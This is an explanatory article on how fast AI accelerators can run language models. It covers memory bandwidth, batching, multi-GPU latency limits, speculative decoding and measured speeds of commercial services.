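# The speed of AI hardware and the gains expected from more efficient circuits

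## How a chip runs a language model, and four meanings of "fast"

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the huge amount of parallel arithmetic that AI models need, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, ranks these chips as the most important physical input to training and running AI systems. Makers usually advertise a chip by its peak FLOP/s, the maximum number of arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part that it can do each second. How fast the chip runs a model also depends on its memory, how many people share it, and what "fast" means, which can be the speed one person sees, the output of the whole machine, the output per joule, or the output per dollar.

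### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model is a program that continues a text. It works in tokens, which are short strings of characters such as whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks. OpenAI estimates that a token of English text averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Models that reason before they answer also produce tokens that the user never sees, and these take up the chip's time too.

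A model consists mostly of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same while the model is in use. The example here is Gemma 4 31B, a Google DeepMind model that anyone can download. Google DeepMind's public data sheet for the model, *Gemma 4 31B*, lists 30.7 billion parameters arranged in 60 layers.

To produce a token, the chip turns the latest token of the text into a list of numbers (5,376 in Gemma 4 31B, according to *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*). The list passes through the layers in order. In each layer, a step called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. Both consist mainly of multiplying the list by large tables of parameters. After the last layer, the chip computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary (about 262,000), and the software picks one.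 This run through all the layers is called a forward pass. Nearly every parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, according to *How fast can an LLM go?*, an essay on the limits of serving speed. That is about 62 billion operations for Gemma 4 31B.

The chosen token is added to the text and becomes part of the input to the next pass. Ordinary generation is therefore serial, so the fiftieth token of an answer cannot be computed until the forty-ninth exists. A thousand chips can split the work of one pass or serve many users at once, but they cannot compute all the tokens of a single answer in parallel. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, treat this as the underlying cause of the hardware problem. They note one exception, diffusion models,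 which generate a rough version of the whole output at once and then refine it over several rounds.

### Prefill, decode and the stored context

The tokens in a user's prompt, by contrast, all exist before the work begins, so the chip can process them together. Engineers call this phase prefill. In the next phase, decode, the model writes its answer token by token.

Different parts of the chip limit the speed of prefill and decode. The chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory on every pass. When it prefills a 1,000-token prompt, it uses one fetch for all 1,000 tokens, so the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching. In decode, it uses each fetch for only one token per user, so the fetching takes longer. Schreiber's *Inference Performance from First Principles* finds that decode takes most of the time in chat, where inputs are short and answers are long. Prefill takes a significant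 share when a model uses tools or searches documents, because these add long inputs.

Attention needs information about every earlier token, and recomputing it for each new token would mean reprocessing the whole text every time. The chip instead stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each past token at each attention layer. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the conversation, and each conversation needs its own. Its size depends heavily on the model's design. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that the cache for Meta's Llama 3 70B takes 1.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens and would take 43 GB at 128,000, compared with 140 GB for the parameters. Gemma 4 31B needs a far smaller cache. Fifty of its 60 layers use only the last 1,024 tokens, and the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a cache size of 1.1 GB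 at 32,000 tokens.

### Where the parameters sit

The memory a model needs depends on its number format, which is the number of bits used to represent each parameter. Gemma 4 31B takes 64 GB at 16 bits, about 31 GB at 8 bits (one byte per parameter), and 19.2 GB in a 4-bit version. Shorter numbers also take less time to move, and chips do arithmetic on them faster. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the bits doubles the operations per second. Shorter numbers cause some loss of accuracy, which developers can reduce by training the model with the rounding already in place. Epoch AI judges that developers had made most of the easy gains from shorter formats by 2025.

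Most AI chips store the parameters in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. Bandwidth is the number of bytes moved per second. A first-generation stack, from 2013, moved 128 GB per second, and Ma and Patterson put a 2026 stack at 2,048 GB per second. Nvidia's B200, a widely used data-centre chip, has 180 GB of usable HBM and a total bandwidth of 8 TB per second, according to *NVIDIA B200*, a specification page from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis.

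Memory on the processor, called SRAM, is much faster but holds much less. The Groq 3 chip that Nvidia sells for rapid decoding has 150 TB per second of SRAM bandwidth. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* compares this with 22 TB per second for the HBM on Nvidia's Rubin chips. But each Groq chip holds only 500 MB, so the 31 GB specimen model would fill 62 of them, leaving no room for a KV cache. Ma and Patterson say that Groq and Cerebras, another chipmaker, planned to rely on SRAM alone but had to add external memory when language models outgrew it.

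### One chip, one user

These figures are enough to work out a speed limit. Suppose one B200 runs Gemma 4 31B at 8 bits for one person. SRAM is too small to keep the parameters between passes, so the chip must read all 31 GB from HBM for every token:

8,000 GB per second ÷ 31 GB ≈ 258 reads per second

Each read takes about 3.9 milliseconds, so the user cannot receive more than about 258 tokens (some 190 words) per second unless the system predicts several tokens at a time. In practice, services are slower than such limits. The limit changes with the number format, to about 125 tokens per second at 16 bits and about 417 with the 4-bit version. A long conversation lowers it slightly. With 32,000 tokens in the cache, the chip reads 32.1 GB per token and the limit drops to 249 tokens per second.

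The arithmetic units are busy for less than 0.4% of the time. At 8 bits the B200 can perform 4,500 trillion operations per second, so the 62 billion operations behind one token take about 14 microseconds, while the memory read takes about 3,900. A new chip with twice the FLOP/s and the same memory would therefore be no faster for this user. Memory, the bottleneck here, has tended to improve more slowly than arithmetic. By Ma and Patterson's count, the 64-bit FLOP/s of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

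To keep the units busy, each read of the parameters would have to serve about 281 tokens. Moving to 4 bits does not change that number on a B200, since the chip does twice as many operations per second on values half the size. The number is similar for other chips. *How fast can an LLM go?* gives 295 for Nvidia's older H100, and *All About Transformer Inference*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, gives 240 for one of Google's TPUs.

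Speculative decoding uses some of the idle arithmetic capacity. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it would process a prompt, and keeps the correct ones. Gemma 4 31B comes with a draft model of 500 million parameters. If each pass yielded three tokens on average, the ceiling of 258 would rise to about 774, before accounting for the time the draft model takes.

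A mixture-of-experts model reduces how much the chip must read for each token. Its feed-forward networks are split into many blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. One version of Gemma 4 is of this type, with 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for any one token. Each layer uses eight of its 128 experts, plus one that every token shares. At 8 bits the chip reads about 3.8 GB per token, and dividing its memory bandwidth by that amount gives a ceiling of roughly 2,100 tokens per second, though at such speeds fixed delays that bandwidth cannot shorten become significant. Every expert must still be in memory, because any token may need any of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the largest open models, uses 49 billion parameters per token but has 1.6 trillion in total, so holding it in memory at 8 bits would take at least nine B200s.

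### Many users, and the four measures

Companies usually use batching, in which a chip handles many users' requests together and each read of the parameters produces one token for every user in the batch. Batching doesn't reduce the reading of KV caches, because each cache belongs to one user and the chip has to read them all.

A hypothetical chip needs 10 milliseconds to read a model's parameters and 1 millisecond to read each user's cache. It draws 1,000 watts however busy it is, and costs $3 an hour. A step therefore takes 11 milliseconds for one user, 20 for ten users, and 50 for forty.

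| Users in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Joules per token | Dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 91 | 11 | 9.17 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 1.25 | 1.04 |

The chip is the same in every row, so its operator can truthfully advertise either 91 or 800 tokens per second. The gains also shrink as users are added. Going from ten users to forty raises the total by only 60% and cuts each user's speed by more than half.

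The four columns of results correspond to four measures. Per-user speed is the number of tokens per second that one user or AI agent receives. Throughput is the number of tokens per second that a chip or system produces for all users together. Energy efficiency is useful work per joule, and price-performance is computing performance per dollar of hardware. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a public benchmark that reports all four for chips in operation, using running cost per million tokens to measure value for money.

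Some of these measures have more than one version. Per-user speed usually leaves out the wait for the first token, which can be long when the prompt is long, and InferenceX gives a separate figure that includes it. Energy per token depends on which equipment is counted. A B200 is rated at 1,000 watts, but SemiAnalysis puts it at 1,710 watts after adding a share of the host computer, networking and cooling. Efficiency in FLOP per joule also differs from efficiency in tokens per joule, because FLOP per joule is typically calculated from a chip's peak arithmetic rate, and a chip decoding for one user runs far below that rate.

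With Gemma 4 31B and long conversations, the B200 runs out of memory before a batch reaches the 281 tokens per read needed to occupy its arithmetic units. The parameters leave 149 GB free, enough for 135 users' caches at 1.1 GB each. Reading the parameters and all the caches takes about 22 milliseconds per step, so each user gets at most 45 tokens per second and the chip produces about 6,000 per second in total. Shorter conversations would leave room for more users. Schreiber points out that mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches, because each expert processes only part of the batch.

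AI forecasters care about these quantities because hardware helps determine how fast an AI can work, how many copies can run at once and what they cost. An agent that needs a million tokens to finish a job takes about 65 minutes at 258 tokens per second and more than five and a half hours at 50. NVIDIA, which sells low-latency hardware, correctly stresses that small delays add up when an agent makes many calls in a row. The number of copies depends on the total throughput of the world's chips, which peak FLOP/s predicts poorly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports a new index that also counts memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Even so, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that on current trends a shortage is probably near, especially for agents with long contexts.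 It predicts that access to the strongest models will become more expensive and that everyday users will shift to smaller, cheaper ones.

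## Theoretical models of how fast a model can run

The ceiling of 258 tokens per second in the last section applies to one chip serving one person. An operator can go faster by spreading each forward pass over many chips, so that each chip reads only a small part of the parameters. *SiFAR* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, notes that this speeds up a model even when it fits on a single GPU. Estimates of how fast a model can run this way have differed widely since 2022, mainly because of different assumptions about how long chips wait for one another.

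### Splitting a multiplication across many GPUs

In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt calculated how fast a forward pass could run with unlimited GPUs, a result he later used in a forecast for 2030. He treated the model as a series of matrix multiplications, usually two per layer, and ignored the steps between them that take less computation. The multiplications have to run one after another, but each can be split across many GPUs.

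An A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU from 2020, takes about 25 microseconds to multiply a batch of 256 tokens by a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters. If the table is split into four blocks of 2,048 by 2,048, each on its own GPU, the time falls to about 6 microseconds. Splitting the table further reduces the time again, until the blocks are so small that each GPU spends longer reading from memory than calculating.

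To find that point, let each block have m rows and m columns, and let the batch contain b tokens. C is the GPU's FLOP/s and M its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. With two bytes per number, each GPU has to do two things:

- perform 2m²b operations, which takes 2m²b/C seconds;
- read its block and its input and write its output, 2m² + 4mb bytes in all, which takes (2m² + 4mb)/M seconds.

The GPU stays busy as long as the first time is at least as long as the second, a condition that simplifies to

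2/m + 1/b ≤ M/C

Small blocks and small batches both make the left side larger. The fastest multiplication that still meets the condition has blocks and batch of the same size, m = b = 3C/M. Putting that size into 2m²b/C gives

time per multiplication = 54C²/M³

For the A100, C is 312 trillion operations per second and M is about 2 trillion bytes per second. The smallest efficient block is then 468 by 468, and the multiplication takes about 0.7 microseconds. The formula omits the width of the model because a wider model needs more GPUs but no more time.

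The formula holds only if the network between machines is fast enough, which requires about 3.8 TB per second for each machine of eight A100s. Steinhardt assumed 2 TB per second for a high-end network, which raises the time per multiplication to about 1.2 microseconds. After allowing for GPUs that reach 30% to 50% of their peak and about 1.5 microseconds of latency, he estimated 4 to 5 microseconds in practice. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, needs 160 multiplications in a row, so its forward pass would take about 0.7 milliseconds. Each user in the batch would get about 1,400 tokens per second, on a cluster of roughly 500 to 2,000 GPUs.

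### Buying speed with idle chips

Steinhardt also calculated how much faster a model could run if its GPUs were left partly idle. Dividing both the block size and the batch size by k reduces the arithmetic on each GPU by a factor of k³ but the memory traffic by only k², so memory traffic then limits the speed. The multiplication becomes k² times faster, while the arithmetic units are busy 1/k of the time.

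With k = 2, the model runs four times as fast at half the utilisation, so each token costs twice as much. Serving the same number of users takes eight times as many GPUs because there are four times as many blocks and two half-sized batches. An operator who could keep repeating this step would get very high speeds at a modest price.

The argument makes three assumptions. The first is that every large operation can be split into blocks in this way. The second is that each operation can reuse what it reads from memory many times when the batch is large. Steinhardt conceded that attention over long texts already broke this assumption, because every user has a separate KV cache. The third is that the only limits are arithmetic, memory bandwidth and the network bandwidth of each machine, which leaves out fixed delays. At k = 10 the ideal A100 multiplication would take under 7 nanoseconds, but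 Steinhardt put memory and network latency at 1 to 2 microseconds. He said that the gain would stop there but did not include the delay in his formula.

### Why fixed delays stop the gain

*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) tries to explain why companies don't serve their models much faster if speed is so cheap. Its theoretical model divides the time for a forward pass into arithmetic, memory reads, sending data over the network, and latency that doesn't shrink when the chips send less data.

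This fixed latency matters most. When several GPUs each multiply part of a table, each ends up with a partial sum, and they have to exchange and add these sums before the next multiplication can begin, a step called an all-reduce. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a short account of the same work, gives a base latency of 30 microseconds for one all-reduce on an eight-GPU H100 machine under a common Nvidia protocol, even if the data is a single byte. That is longer than Steinhardt's entire multiplication, which takes 4 to 5 microseconds.

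The number of all-reduces depends on how the operator splits the weight matrices across GPUs. *SiFAR* counts two per layer for the usual method. Erdil assumes four, because with many GPUs it is better to split the matrices along both dimensions, and each of the four consecutive multiplications in a layer then needs its own all-reduce.

The simplest version of his model has unlimited network bandwidth and a delay of 1 microsecond for each hop between GPUs. With N GPUs arranged in a square grid, an all-reduce involves √N of them and takes 2(√N − 1) hops. The time per token is then

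layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1) + parameter bytes ÷ (N × memory bandwidth)

Adding GPUs lengthens the first part and shortens the second. The table gives the formula's results for Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, running on H100s, each with 3.3 TB per second of memory bandwidth.

| GPUs | Waiting for all-reduces (ms) | Reading parameters (ms) | Tokens per second for each user (to nearest 5) |
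|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 21.2 | 45 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 155 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 235 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 160 |

The k² gain ends at 26 GPUs, beyond which extra chips slow the model down, however much the operator is willing to pay.

### The cube-root and square-root rules

For large models, the shortest possible time per token in this simple version is approximately

3 × (total hop delay)^(2/3) × (time for one GPU to read all the parameters)^(1/3)

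where the total hop delay is the number of layers times the all-reduces per layer times the delay per hop. Reading time is inversely proportional to bandwidth, so the highest speed grows only with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Eight times the bandwidth gives about twice the speed, and doubling the bandwidth gives about 26% more. Cutting the hop delay to an eighth would make the model four times as fast.

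On a single chip serving one user, by contrast, eight times the bandwidth gives up to eight times the speed. The cube-root rule for many chips gives a much smaller gain because the best number of GPUs changes. With memory eight times as fast, the best number falls to a quarter of what it was, so much of the benefit is that the operator needs fewer chips. Ma and Patterson also point out that better memory can reduce communication delays by letting fewer chips run the same model. The cube root is an approximation, and for Llama 3 70B the full formula gives about 2.4 times the speed for eight times the bandwidth, rather than twice.

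A larger model is slower because it has more parameters to read and usually more layers, each with its own all-reduces. If the number of layers grows as the fourth root of the parameter count, as was roughly true of DeepMind's Chinchilla family, speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the parameter count. A model with four times the parameters then runs at half the speed.

Erdil compares both rules with data. Google's best times for its PaLM models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Given the smallest model's time, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. The Groq chips of the time had up to 80 TB per second of on-chip bandwidth, 24 times as much as an H100. The cube-root rule therefore predicts a speedup of 2.9 times, and Groq's service was generally two to three times as fast as the fastest one on Nvidia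 chips. The agreement is good for such a crude model, but Erdil warns against making too much of it, since several effects he left out seem to cancel.

The rules apply to short contexts. For a user with a context of 100,000 tokens, Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, must read 36 GB of KV cache to generate each token. Each user's cache must be read separately, even when requests are batched. With H100s rented at $2 an hour, this reading alone costs about $6 per million tokens. Extra bandwidth is therefore worth more for long contexts than the cube-root rule implies.

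### Speculative decoding

An operator who cannot shorten the reads and the waits can still get more tokens out of each one with speculative decoding, which the last section introduced. A round goes as follows:

1. The small draft model generates a few tokens one after another, and the software records how probable the draft model considered each.
2. The large model processes all of them at once and computes its own probability for each.
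3. The software keeps a proposed token if the large model considers it at least as probable as the draft model did. Otherwise it keeps the token with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
4. At the first rejection it discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement token, using probabilities that correct for the draft model's errors.

The resulting text has exactly the same probability distribution as text from the large model alone, so its quality is the same. If the large model always picks its most likely token, the text itself is identical (*Exstill*, 2026).

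The gain depends on how often the proposals survive. Suppose the large model accepts each one with probability α, and the draft model proposes γ of them. A round then yields on average

(1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α) tokens

With α = 0.8 and γ = 5, each check yields an average of 3.36 tokens. Erdil typically found acceptance rates between 0.7 and 0.9 when smaller Llama models drafted for larger ones. If Llama 3 8B drafts for Llama 3.1 405B, the square-root rule implies that a draft pass takes about a seventh as long as a full one. Five draft passes and one check therefore take as long as 1.71 full passes, which makes generation almost twice as fast as usual (3.36 / 1.71). Erdil's detailed model also predicts that speed doubles for this pair at the same cost per token. It predicts a gain of 66% for Llama 3 70B, which is closer in size to its draft model.

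The doubling can come at no extra cost because fast decoding leaves the arithmetic units mostly idle. Checking five tokens takes more arithmetic than producing one, but the large model still reads its parameters only once and performs one set of all-reduces. A small draft model adds little work.

A busy system has less idle capacity for checking tokens. *Exstill* treats the check as adding no time only while verifying several tokens takes no longer than writing one, and the added time grows with more users and more experts. *Speculative Decoding* (2026) tested the main variants in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and found that checking still took the largest share of the time. The acceptance rate also varied between requests, datasets and positions in the text, so a single α is a simplification.

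Better drafting can make a model well over twice as fast. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops serving software, reported 606 tokens per second with one speculative method and 1,120 with another, both for Ling-3.0-flash on four Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. But *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light* (2025) proves that every deterministic scheme has an upper limit, which depends on how many tokens the large model can check in parallel and how unpredictable its output is.

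### What speed costs

Erdil's full model adds KV caches, mixture-of-experts models, limited network bandwidth and more realistic delays. It also assumes GPUs sustain only 70% of their peak arithmetic and 75% of their peak bandwidth. He searches over GPU counts and batch sizes to find the fastest arrangement at each price. The table compares the highest speed, regardless of cost, with a compromise he derives by assuming customers pay more for faster tokens. All figures are for H100s at $2 an hour with speculative decoding.

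| Model | Highest speed, tokens per second | GPUs | Compromise speed, tokens per second | GPUs | Cost per million tokens at the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (8-bit) | 189 | 24 | 107 | 7 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (8-bit) | 122 | 48 | 61 | 8 | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (8-bit) | 215 | 14 | 116 | 54 | $1.10 |

Llama 3 70B reaches its highest speed when 24 GPUs serve a single request. At the compromise, it runs at a little over half that speed, but seven GPUs serve 136 requests at once. DeepSeek-V3 uses more GPUs at the compromise than at its highest speed because a batch of 247 requests activates nearly all its experts, while a single request activates only a few.

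In the same model, better hardware appears to have lowered cost more than it has raised speed. Erdil calculates a maximum for Llama 3 70B of 105 tokens per second on the V100, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100, three successive generations of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. At a fixed cost per token, each generation was about 25% faster and required half as many GPUs. Shortening the parameters from 16 bits to 4 has a similar effect, raising the compromise speed from 83 to 122 tokens per second and cutting the cost by two thirds, from $0.70 to $0.23 per million tokens.

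### The LIMINAL limit study

Erdil's delays are those of Nvidia's communication software on H100s, and engineers may be able to shorten them. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, asked what chips could do if the delays were close to the shortest that any hardware has demonstrated. They work at Nvidia and call their model LIMINAL. It computes

time per token = the longer of arithmetic time and memory time + waiting time

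Memory time is the size of the parameters and KV caches divided by the combined bandwidth of all the chips. For the waiting time, the calculation assumes three exchanges per layer, each lasting 200 nanoseconds in a small group of chips and 1.5 microseconds in a group of more than 16. It also assumes that chips fetch data from memory perfectly in advance and that software adds no delay.

For Llama 3 405B serving one user, the formula gives a maximum of 86 tokens per second on 8 chips with current high-bandwidth memory, and 776 on 128 chips. Sixteen times the hardware gives only nine times the speed because, on 128 chips, waiting across the 126 layers takes up 0.57 of the 1.29 milliseconds per token. Arithmetic has little effect on these speeds, and with small batches the chips use 1% or less of their arithmetic capacity.

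Davies and colleagues expect more from faster memory than Erdil does. They find that quadrupling the bandwidth would make a model run about three times as fast, while the cube-root rule gives 1.6 times. They keep the number of chips high, and their shorter delays mean that memory takes up a larger share of each step. The gains shrink as bandwidth rises further, and communication between chips then becomes the main bottleneck.

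The paper concludes that hardware can easily reach 2,000 tokens per second for each user. In a later talk, Sankaralingam, in *Serving Intelligence*, one of the paper's authors, raised the figure for established technologies to 5,000. His results vary greatly between models:

| Model | Parameters used per token, by his count | Tokens per second for one user, 8 chips | Tokens per second for one user, 128 chips |
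|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5 billion | 3,200 | 5,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 43 billion | does not fit | 2,600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 billion | 522 | 2,400 |
| Llama 3 70B | 68 billion | 381 | 2,100 |
| Llama 3 405B | 402 billion | 80 | 780 |

Of these, only GPT-OSS-120B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses few parameters per token, reaches 5,000. DeepSeek-V3's ceiling was about 660 in the paper and is 2,400 in the talk, both on 128 chips with the same type of memory. The paper's formula assumed that every token must wait while all 671 billion parameters are read, whereas the talk appears to count only the experts in use. The figures for the two Llama models, which have no experts, barely changed. The headline figure of 5,000 therefore depends a good deal on the choice of model and on a correction to which parameters are counted.

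Sankaralingam says that 50,000 to 100,000 tokens per second would need new algorithms, along with flexible hardware that is good at caching, fetching data in advance, and synchronising within and between chips. Faster memory would not be enough, as a calculation with LIMINAL's numbers shows. Generating 100,000 tokens per second, one at a time, leaves 10 microseconds for each. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and three exchanges per layer at 200 nanoseconds each take about 37 microseconds in total. Even with instantaneous memory and arithmetic, the model could not exceed roughly 27,000 passes per second. Generating tokens faster than that would require fewer sequential steps or several tokens from each pass. According to the paper, even 10,000 tokens per second would need smaller models, shorter contexts or more parallel generation.

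Running at the maximum speed also wastes a lot of energy. For Llama 3 70B with short contexts, Davies and colleagues find that slowing each user from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second yields nearly 30 times as many tokens per joule, because many users can then share each read. Sankaralingam estimates more generally that a service 5% to 10% slower can be more than five times as efficient. Few operators would have reason to refuse that trade, so customers should normally see speeds below what the hardware allows.

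### How close real machines come

Davies and colleagues tested LIMINAL against an H100 GPU on one multiplication from Llama 3 405B. LIMINAL predicted 146 microseconds, but the chip took 736. Part of the gap came from launching each kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU, and part came from waiting for data that the chip had not fetched in advance. They also compared LIMINAL with a detailed simulator of a commercial chip. For Llama 3 70B, the simulator predicted 463 tokens per second and LIMINAL predicted 1,053.

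Simple ceilings tend to be more accurate when memory is slow, because fixed delays are then a smaller part of each step. Dividing bandwidth by model size gives about 19 tokens per second for an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on a phone, and Patel and Singh report that current flagship phones run at about that speed. For the much faster memory of eight B200s, SemiAnalysis calculates a ceiling of 3,047 tokens per second per user on GLM-5, a large mixture-of-experts model, but says that latency keeps GPUs far below this in practice.

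Inefficient software can also make a model run slower than the formulas predict. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured decoding on Nvidia's L4, a smaller data-centre GPU, where a 16-bit model took 62 milliseconds per step, close to the limit set by memory. Storing the parameters in 4 bits should have cut that to about 16 milliseconds. Two common 4-bit programs took 59 and 45 milliseconds, while a third, with code tuned for that generation of chip, took 17.

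All these models also assume a particular kind of language model. Steinhardt's count of two operations per parameter holds only if a pass uses each parameter once, and he expected future models to break this rule. Looped models, which run the same layers several times for each token, already do. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) adapts the bandwidth ceiling to them by counting a new memory read for every loop. The looped model Huginn-3.5B reached 74% of the adapted ceiling, while another, Ouro-2.6B, reached only 18%. Ouro runs 192 layer steps per token, and its GPU was idle 65% of the time, mostly waiting for kernels to launch.

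Other designs raise the maximum speed. Google's PaLM models compute attention and the feed-forward network in parallel, which can reduce the all-reduces in Erdil's model from four per layer to two. By his formula, this makes a large model about 1.6 times as fast on the same chips. DeepSeek-V3 has more than five times as many parameters as Mistral Large 2, but it stores only about 60 KB of KV cache per token of context, compared with 360 KB for Mistral Large 2. These formulas don't apply to diffusion models, because their speed depends on the number of refinement rounds.

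## Measured speeds of chips and services in use

Users of leading AI models in late 2026 typically receive about 45 to 80 tokens per second. The hardware can go much faster. Gemma 4 31B, the example model in the first section, ran at 36 tokens per second on Google's ordinary service in April 2026. In August it ran at 3,431 tokens per second on a rack of chips that Nvidia sells for fast decoding.

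### Ordinary services and fast modes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their closed models or how many users share each machine, so outside testers can measure only what one customer receives. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI services, defines output speed in its *Comparison of Models* as the number of output tokens divided by the total request time, including the wait for the first token. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, since replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra, ran at 45 to 49 tokens per second, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current Claude Fable 5.2, ran at 55 to 69 tokens per second, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*.

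These ranges cover several effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. The setting barely changes how fast GPT-6 Astra generates tokens, but it greatly changes how long a customer waits. In Artificial Analysis' test suite, the model took 3.1 minutes per task at low effort and 19.2 minutes at maximum effort, mainly because it generated about five times as many tokens at maximum. The answer began after 3 seconds at low effort and 200 seconds at maximum. For Google's Gemini 4 models, Artificial Analysis' *Google* lists the time per task instead of tokens per second. Gemini 4 Neon took 23.6 minutes at its highest setting and Gemini 4 Carbon took 32.8, both longer than GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort.

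Smaller closed models can be several times as fast. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at over 280 tokens per second when it came out in May. Cerebras quotes a lower figure of 181 tokens per second from Artificial Analysis's test with a 10,000-token prompt.

The sizes of open models are public. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses an estimated 50 billion of them per token, and runs at 62 tokens per second, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* gives 78 tokens per second for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which uses 49 billion parameters per token. Gemma 4 31B uses fewer parameters per token than either, but Dataconomy's *Gemma 4 31B (Reasoning)* (2026), which republishes Artificial Analysis data, gives a speed of only 35.9 tokens per second on Google's service.

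Batching probably explains that figure. Hardware limits can't, since a single B200 could give one user up to 258 tokens per second. The fully loaded B200 in the first section gives each user at most 45, which is not far from Google's speed. The match may be partly coincidence, because Google runs its own TPUs and does not disclose its batch sizes. But Google offers the model free of charge, so it has a strong reason to put many users on each chip.

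Customers can pay more for a fast mode. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises up to 2.5 times the standard speed for twice the price, $80 instead of $40 per million output tokens. If the standard speed is the same as Fable 5.1's, the fast mode would reach roughly 140 to 170 tokens per second. OpenAI also charges double, according to its *GPT-6 Astra*. Vercel, which routes customers' requests to AI models, reports a median of 84 tokens per second on live traffic in *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*. That is 1.7 to 1.9 times Artificial Analysis' figures for the standard mode, although the two companies may measure speed differently.

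The premium has fallen quickly. Anthropic's first fast mode, introduced in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, cost six times the normal price for the same 2.5-fold gain (Willison, 2026).

### The speed-throughput curve

Fast modes cost more because serving each user faster yields fewer tokens per chip. SemiAnalysis' InferenceX benchmark, originally called InferenceMax, measures this tradeoff. According to Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO*, SemiAnalysis reruns the tests every night on hundreds of combinations of chips and software. The tests vary the number of simultaneous requests each combination serves, and the results form a curve of throughput per GPU against speed per user.

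Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, give the two ends of one such curve:

| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for each GPU | Cost per million tokens at $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5,900 | $0.14 |
| 260 | 200 | $4.17 |

The last column uses the hourly price from the example in the first section. Users get about ten times the speed, but the GPU does about a thirtieth of the work.

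MLPerf Inference, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures single points on such a curve. It limits the wait for the first token and the time between tokens, and companies submit the highest throughput they can reach within those limits. Another of its tests measures throughput without any such limits. InferenceX shows the whole range, so it is more useful for seeing what an operator gives up for speed.

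Better software can raise the top speed of the same chips. GPUs normally run a model as thousands of separate kernels, and starting and finishing each one takes time. TileRT compiles the entire decoding process into one kernel that stays on the GPU. It overlaps arithmetic, memory reads and communication, and it can give one GPU a different job from the rest. Shan and colleagues tested it on GLM-5.1, a model with 744 billion parameters, with one user and about 8,000 tokens of input. Eight B200s produced 340 tokens per second. The previous best was 181, from a 72-GPU Nvidia system that had the advantage of a shorter number format.

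With 1,000 tokens of input, TileRT reached 494 tokens per second, less than a third of the roughly 1,500 times per second that eight B200s could read the active parameters at 8 bits. Shan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to memory latency, which has not improved from one GPU generation to the next even as bandwidth has doubled or tripled.

TileRT handles only one request at a time on each eight-GPU server, and engineers must adapt it to every new model design. Xiaomi and the Chinese developer Z.ai use it for their high-speed services. This lets them sell a fast mode on GPUs they already own and move those GPUs back to ordinary work when demand falls.

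### Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX

The Groq 3 LPX rack uses no HBM. It holds 256 of the SRAM-only Groq chips described in the first section. Together the chips have 128 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 40 PB per second (40 million GB per second), according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Nvidia acquired the design in a $20 billion licensing and hiring deal with the startup Groq in December 2025. In August 2026, Nvidia announced that the rack was in full production and that Nebius would be the first cloud company to use it.

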